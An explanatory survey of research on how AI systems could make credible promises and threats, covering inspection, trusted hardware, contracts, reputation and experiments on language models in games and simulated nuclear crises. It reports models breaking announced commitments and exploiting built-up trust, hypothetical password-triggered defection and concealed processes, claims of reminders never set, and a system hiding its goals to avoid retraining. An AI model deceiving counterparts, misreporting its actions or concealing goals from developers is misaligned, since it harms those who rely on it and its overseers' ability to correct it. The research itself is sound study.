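The researchers also had to adjust the models' usual behaviour before testing surrogate goals. In early trials, some models never gave in to threats, so they would have treated both kinds of threat alike even without a surrogate goal. Even strong models often gave in as much to pointless threats, such as spending $100 on baking pineapple pizzas, as to ordinary ones. The researchers wrote prompts to correct both problems, so the results provide little evidence about whether the models respond sensibly to threats in general.

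The models could only give in or refuse, so it was easy to define what counted as the same response to each kind of threat. A real business might answer a threat of negative advertising by preparing a positive campaign, and it isn't clear what the equivalent response to a threat to burn money would be. The experimenters also assigned the threats, so no threatener had to decide whether to believe in the surrogate or target it. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest measuring how much other agents can extract with each kind of threat.

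## Commitment devices available to AI systems

Much of the theory so far assumes that agents can prove things about themselves, for instance that they have a surrogate goal or would refuse to pay a blackmailer. In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, Leskelä asks how advanced AI systems might do this when no system is strong enough to enforce agreements among the others.

She looks for methods that work for many kinds of commitment, not only where circumstances happen to help, as when someone lends an expensive camera to a sibling. The methods also shouldn't depend much on how the AI systems are built, and they should cost less than the agreements they make possible are worth. She finds serious drawbacks in every method she considers.

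The table lists the main devices, what each one fixes, and what a sceptical counterpart would have to check.

| Device | What it fixes | What others have to check |
|---|---|---|
| Changing one's own code or goals | how the agent will choose later | that the change is real and nobody will undo it |
| Showing code or weights | nothing by itself | what the code or weights will do |
| Trusted hardware | which program runs | the chip and its maker |
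| A simple mechanism or delegate | one response to one kind of event | the mechanism and its surroundings |
| Cryptographic contract | a payment under stated conditions | the contract's code and its source of facts |
| Reputation | nothing, but it makes a breach costly | past behaviour |

### Changing one's own code or goals

A program can bind itself by rewriting the part of its code that makes a decision. Two agents whose goals are short formulas could go further and merge their goals, an idea Leskelä takes from Wei Dai. They could build a single successor that maximises a weighted sum of those goals, then hand their resources over to it. Neither would then have to rely on the other to keep a promise, though they would still have to bargain over the weights.

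Most AI systems today are neural networks, which have no such formula to edit, only numbers called weights that training adjusts. Changing one disposition means training the network further, which may change others, as fine-tuning did in the tests of surrogate goals.

An agent that modifies itself can also keep a copy of its old self, or leave someone else able to reverse the change. A system whose developer retrains it every few months can't bind itself for longer than that.

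### Why seeing the weights is not enough

FairBot can prove what a short program will do from its code. Anyone who has a neural network's weights can run it and see what it does with a particular input. But a commitment covers every situation in which the agent might have to keep it, and nobody knows how to work out from a large network's weights what it will do in all of them. Leskelä points out that biologists have mapped all 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* and still mostly can't explain how they produce its behaviour.

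Testing gives only statistical assurance. If a system keeps its promise in 1,000 independent tests, an observer can be 95 percent confident that it breaks promises less than about 0.3 percent of the time, but only in situations like the ones in the tests. A system that defects only when it reads a certain password would pass every test unless a tester happened to guess the password.

Small changes in a situation can greatly alter a model's behaviour. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models on 1,535 scenarios based on simple games, such as two defence ministers deciding whether to limit autonomous weapons. In the scenarios built on the Prisoner's Dilemma, both sides cooperated 47 percent of the time on average. When shown only the payoffs, without the stories, the same models with the same weights defected about 91 percent of the time.

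Researchers are trying to make networks easier to interpret, for instance by building them from separate modules that people can examine one at a time. Leskelä doubts that this would make an agent trustworthy, because a capable agent could use an honest-looking module for a dishonest purpose. She also thinks AI systems might be worse than humans at reading one another, because humans share an evolutionary history and are adapted to living together, while AI systems may be trained in very different ways.

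She thinks this could improve, because AI systems may redesign themselves to be easier to understand if being trusted benefits them. Early systems would then be poor at making commitments, even if they were better than people at most other things, and their successors would be much better at it. She wrote this when AI progress came mainly from training in large simulated environments, but language models are equally opaque in the way she describes.

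### Whether the inspected system is the one that acts

When an agent commits by showing its code, others may be unable to inspect the code in full, and even a perfect inspection is useless if the agent changes afterwards. *Conditional Recall* (2025) lists both problems among the main difficulties with this kind of commitment.

A trusted chip can solve part of the problem by signing a statement that it is running weights with a particular digital fingerprint. The fingerprint is short, but it will almost certainly change if anyone alters a single number in the weights. The chip signs with a secret key that its maker built in. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) lists such hardware among the devices to which agents could delegate increasingly sophisticated commitments.

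The signature is only as trustworthy as the chip. The chip's maker could leak the key, and the machine's owner might find a way to tamper with the chip or switch it off. The fingerprint would also have to cover the system's instructions, memory and tools, because the same weights can produce very different behavior under different instructions.

A company could also run one copy of a system on the trusted chip, where it keeps a truce, and a second copy elsewhere that breaks it. Leskelä describes a similar trick, in which an agent secretly starts a process before making itself transparent. An inspector would then find an honest agent and miss what it had already done. To rule out such tricks, the inspector would have to examine much of the agent's surroundings as well as the agent.

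An agent that shows its weights also gives the other side a copy to run. This helps the agent in Chicken, but it is a disadvantage in a negotiation where the agent wants to hide how little it would accept.

### Simple devices and contracts that carry themselves out

An agent too complicated to inspect can hand one decision to something simple. Leskelä's example is a Soviet system that could retaliate for a nuclear attack when triggered by sensors alone. An enemy can understand such a device without understanding the Soviet leadership, but has to know it exists, and Leskelä notes that the Soviets hardly mentioned theirs.

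Such a device is easy to check because it is simple, but its simplicity also makes it hard to use well. It can't distinguish an attack from an event its builders didn't foresee. Unusual weather, for example, has brought nuclear forces close to launching by mistake. Most useful agreements between AI systems would also be too complex for a mechanism that everyone can understand at a glance, and a clever agent still chooses where to put the device and what to connect it to.

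A delegate can be more flexible. An agent could train a separate negotiator for a single bargain and let the other side watch the whole training process. But carrying out the deal afterwards may require an agent that is more capable than the negotiator and as hard to check as the original agent.

Smart contracts, also called cryptographic contracts, are programs that move money when certain conditions hold, without a court or other third party to enforce them (*Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, 2023). One weakness of the house buyer's bet is that the seller can pay the third party to cancel it. The buyer could instead lock $5,000 in a program that has no cancellation clause and destroys the money if he pays more than $16,000, which would leave no third party for the seller to pay.

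But the program needs information about what he paid. If it relies on the public record of sales, he and the seller can record a price of $16,000 and settle the rest in cash. A contract that depends on events outside the computer network is only as reliable as whoever reports them. Smart contracts therefore suit financial agreements much better than promises about, say, how an AI system will use its weapons.

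*Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) argues that theorists should learn from these contracts because people already use them against opponents with strong reasons to cheat. The sums at stake range from several million to billions of dollars. Much of the paper's evidence concerns "maximal extractable value", the profit available to those who decide which transactions a network accepts and in what order. For example, someone who sees a large purchase waiting can buy first and resell at a higher price.

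Control over transaction order also matters in commitment races. If two agents each try to lock in a demand for $9 through the same network, whoever orders the transactions decides which demand comes first, and could sell the first position to the higher bidder.

### Relying on other agents

Agents that can't check one another might build a much more powerful system to do it for them. Leskelä imagines an arbitrator that only verifies whether an agent means to keep an agreement and doesn't punish anyone. Agents with very different aims could accept this arbitrator more easily than they would accept a government. If they built it together, no single agent could easily bias it.

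Nobody knows how much more capable such an arbitrator would have to be than the agents it oversees. It would have to become more capable as they did, and running it might take more resources than the agreements were worth. *Conditional Recall* adds that mediators can have interests of their own, as when an auctioneer uses his knowledge of the bids to raise the price.

A network of partial trust would take less work. Suppose agent A trusts B because they share many parts, and B trusts C because they have worked together for years. A and C can then verify an agreement through B, even though they can't read each other. Leskelä thinks trust passes along such chains fairly well, but errors add up. If each judgement is 90 percent reliable and the errors are independent, all five judgements in a chain of five are correct only about 59 percent of the time.

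Reputation works for AI systems much as it does for people, though an agent that can copy itself or change its name can abandon a bad record more easily. A good record also reveals little about how an agent will act when the stakes are larger. Suppose an agent expects to earn $20 from future partners who trust it. It will keep a promise if it could gain $10 by breaking it, but not if it could gain $50. Until it has the chance to gain $50, it behaves just like an agent that would never break its word. Leskelä thinks this would be a serious problem among AI systems competing to expand, since an agent that expects to eliminate its rivals also expects few future dealings with them.

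Most of these methods suit promises better than threats because they need the other side's help. An agent that wants to trade has a reason to put effort into checking its partner's sincerity, whereas the target of a threat would rather not find out whether it is sincere. Lawyers also won't draw up a contract that obliges a kidnapper to kill his hostages. The exception is the simple automatic device, which suits destructive threats well and trade poorly. If Leskelä is right, AI systems could become much better at cooperating without becoming equally good at extortion, except through crude threats of destruction.

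### Whether language models do what they announce

Experiments usually give current language models none of these devices. The models say what they will do but remain free to do something else, so the results show how reliable their statements are when nothing binds them.

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in six games for groups of three to five players. Each model read the rules, its own announcement and the other players' announcements, then chose an action. The models broke their announcements in 56.6 percent of cases on average. The rate ranged from 29.4 percent for a small Qwen model to 68.2 percent for Gemini 3 Flash.

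Some of these broken promises hurt nobody. In one game, every player loses $5 if nobody volunteers. If somebody does, the volunteers get nothing and the others get $1. If three players announce that they will volunteer, one of them can withdraw and gain $1 without hurting the rest. Models broke their promises 72.9 percent of the time when they could gain without harming the group, and 38.4 percent of the time when their gain harmed it.

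The experimenters wrote the announcements and instructed each model to maximise its own outcome. A model that ignored an announcement written for it might still keep a promise it made itself.

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed the first of these limits. Groups of five models played ten rounds of each game. In every round, each model wrote a private plan, made a public announcement, saw the others' announcements, and then acted. The models were GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6.

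How often a model did what it had announced depended mostly on the game. Claude never broke an announcement in a game where everyone's reward depends on the least effort anyone makes, but it broke 61.9 percent of them in a volunteering game. Llama broke 98.6 percent of its announcements in a game about whether to go to a bar that may be crowded.

A broken announcement wasn't always selfish either. In one game, five diners split a restaurant bill equally. Each gets a payoff of 3 if they all order the cheap dish and 2 if they all order the expensive one, but each does better by ordering the expensive dish whatever the others do. GPT-5.2 broke 96.7 percent of its announcements, and its groups all ordered the expensive dish. Llama broke 98.4 percent of its announcements in the opposite direction, ordering the cheap dish after saying it would order the expensive one, and its groups averaged a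 payoff of 2.99.

Some models became more honest with experience. In the restaurant game, Claude broke all of its announcements in the first round, 6 percent in the second, and between 12 and 28 percent in later rounds. GPT-5.2 broke more than 90 percent in every round.

Another problem arose in groups that mixed models, where some models treated announcements as binding and others treated them as cheap talk. The resulting differences in payoff appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. An agent that keeps its word is therefore at risk from one that doesn't regard its own announcements as promises.

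The two studies' results seem to conflict on whether models break promises knowingly. In the first, most models broke promises without mentioning it in their reasoning. In the second, the private plan usually described the deviation, and where models broke their word most often, it did so in over 90 percent of cases. The difference may come from the questions. The second study asked models to write down both what they would announce and what they would do, whereas the first asked only for an action and a brief reason.

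### Threats in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) studied threats as well as promises. He had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides publicly signalled their intentions and separately chose an action, without seeing the other's choice for that turn. The actions ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and Payne gave each a score of up to 1,000 that the models didn't see.

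Signals matched actions about 70 percent of the time overall, but only half the time for Gemini. Claude's reliability depended on the stakes:

| Claude's action | Matched its signal | Milder than its signal | Harsher than its signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (below 200) | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| Middle (200–500) | 27% | 3% | 70% |
| High (above 500) | 40% | 0% | 60% |

Payne reads this as a strategy of building trust when stakes are low and then exploiting it. That fits Leskelä's warning about reputation, but the table exaggerates the pattern. It appears to sort turns by the action Claude took, so a turn in which Claude made a severe threat but didn't carry it out is grouped with the low actions. The harshest actions also leave little room for a harsher signal. Still, the figures show that Claude's opponents couldn't rely on its signals as an upper limit on its actions.

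Opponents in these games de-escalated after only 25 percent of the 268 nuclear-level actions, which included threats and demonstrations as well as attacks. Judging whether the threats had any effect would also require knowing how often opponents de-escalated after milder actions. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing. A threat that demands a concession is unlikely to work against such opponents, however credible it is.

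GPT-5.2 showed that an agent's past behaviour can mislead opponents trying to predict it. In games without a deadline, it was restrained and lost all four of its matches against other models. With a deadline, it won six of eight and used tactical nuclear weapons in every game. In one of these games, it signalled a more aggressive move on the second-to-last turn than it made. Its opponent predicted that it would stop short of nuclear weapons, citing its habit of not following through. GPT-5.2 then chose a large nuclear campaign, which the simulation's random accidents turned into all-out war.

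These results come from a small number of games, and no scenario was run both with and without a deadline, so other differences between the scenarios may explain part of the change. Payne also gave the leaders personalities and described one to the models as unpredictable, so Gemini was partly playing an assigned role when it wrote that its reputation for unpredictability was a tool.

### What contracts and mediators add

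Cobben and colleagues tested whether commitment devices would help in their scenarios by adding a paragraph to the prompt that described one of five arrangements. In the baseline, six models chose the best action for the group 62 percent of the time. A mediator who privately recommended an action to each side raised this rate by 31 percentage points, while binding contracts raised it by only 3.

In the scenarios based on Chicken, contracts raised the crash rate from 6 percent to 38 percent. The rate was 26 percent when the two sides could only exchange messages about their intentions. Models often went straight when told that the other side would swerve, and they crashed because both sides had been told this.

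An enforced contract requiring both drivers to swerve would have prevented this, because neither could have gone straight. The models were only told that a contract existed, and they could ignore it. The experiment therefore tests how models react to being told about a commitment, not what enforced contracts could achieve. This is still useful to know because people will often describe commitments to models in words.

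In *CoopEval* (2026), each model proposes a contract or a mediator, then votes for every proposal it would accept, and the group's choice is based on those votes. The contracts let a player share what it gains when another player gives up some of its own payoff to cooperate. Both players take part because, as *CoopEval* notes, economists have shown that payments each player promises separately won't produce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) summarises the results as showing that contracts and mediation work particularly well among capable models.

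Contracts also need somebody to interpret them. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had models trade while finding their way to a goal, in a game where helping requires an early sacrifice and brings a benefit only later. Some contracts were translated into code that carried out the terms, while others stayed in ordinary language and had to be reinterpreted when they were applied. The models could do better with contracts they negotiated themselves than with ordinary trading.

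### Promises an agent has no means to keep

A promise can fail even if the agent is willing to keep it. A chatbot that says "I will remind you tomorrow" may have no way to run tomorrow unless the user writes to it again. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) call a promise of later action an "empty commitment" if nothing in the agent's tools or setup can carry it out.

In one study, four small open models received 293 requests, such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning". With no tools and no information about their setup, the models failed in 45.9 percent of responses. They promised something they couldn't do in 37.2 percent, and claimed to have done something they hadn't, such as setting a reminder, in 8.7 percent. A much larger model, GPT-6.1 Sol, failed in 4.4 percent. Its rate was lower mostly because it told users what it couldn't do, but the figure is less certain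 because GPT-6.1 Sol also judged the responses.

Giving the small models a scheduling tool lowered their failure rate to 14.8 percent. But in 7.6 percent of the promises that needed the tool, a model said it would remind the user and never called it, so it had a way to commit itself and didn't use it.

Tang and colleagues compared three remedies. The table shows the change in failures, in percentage points, and how much more often models with a scheduler refused requests they could have met.

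| Remedy | Failures with no tools | Failures with a scheduler | Needless refusals with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the setup to the model | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Add rules about when it may promise | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check each reply and rewrite bad ones | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

The automatic checker was too strict and sometimes counted an honest refusal as a failure. After allowing for all such errors, Tang and colleagues still put the failure rate without tools at at least 31.5 percent. They wrote about half of the requests from templates, and the models failed less often on requests from real voice assistants (26.2 percent).

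These failures are much easier to detect than insincerity. Anyone who knows that an agent has no tool for making calls can tell immediately that it can't keep a promise to phone tomorrow. A counterpart could therefore check whether the agent is able to keep a promise before considering its motives.

### Promises between people and AI systems

Leskelä sets aside the question of whether AI systems could make credible commitments to people. It is also hard for people to make credible commitments to AI systems, because a developer can copy, retrain or delete a system that has no comparable power over the developer.

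Suppose a developer suspects that a system is hiding goals and offers to spend money on something the system values if it reveals them. Once it does, the developer can retrain it and keep the money. A system that reasoned backward would foresee this and say nothing, even if both sides would have been better off with the deal. The Stuart kings also had difficulty making credible promises to their lenders, but the lenders could at least see whether the king had repaid others.

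Suppose the payment is worth 5 to the system, keeping its goals hidden is worth 2, and being retrained without payment is worth 0. The system does better to reveal its goals if the chance of payment is above 40 percent. But developers also test systems with fake offers that the system may be unable to tell from real ones. If half of the offers are tests that never pay, revealing is worthwhile only if the system believes that developers keep more than 80 percent of their real promises. If more than 60 percent are tests, revealing isn't worthwhile even if developers keep every real promise.

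Proof of payment doesn't easily solve this, because the developer controls what the system reads and could forge the proof. The developer could also train the system to trust such offers, but then the system's trust would no longer be evidence that the offers were genuine.

One way to make a promise credible is to have a third party enforce it. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein proposed in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that AI systems should have legal rights to make contracts, own property and sue. Developers would then have what Schelling called the right to be sued, which would make their promises more credible. This would work only if courts upheld the rights and legislatures didn't withdraw them once they became expensive. The law would also have to stop a developer from retraining a system so that it no longer wanted to sue, and decide which of a system's many copies owned its property.

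Two proposals from 2025 depend less on new law. Julian Stastny and colleagues explored deals with early AI systems that might be working against their developers, and Lukas Finnveden argued for policies of honesty towards AI systems. For example, a developer could reserve a phrase for true statements and never use it in a test. In the example above, an offer marked with the phrase would need only a 40 percent chance of payment, however many unmarked tests the system had seen.

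The system would still need a reason to trust the phrase, and a single careless experimenter could destroy its value. A public record would help, since later models learn from text that describes how developers treated earlier ones. The developer could also give the money to an outside trustee before making the offer. This would remove the temptation to keep it, but the developer would still have to prove to the system that the trustee exists.

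The developer's power to retrain a system also weakens the system's promises. People may have good evidence that the system intends to keep a promise, but if the developer retrains it before the promise falls due, it may no longer intend to.
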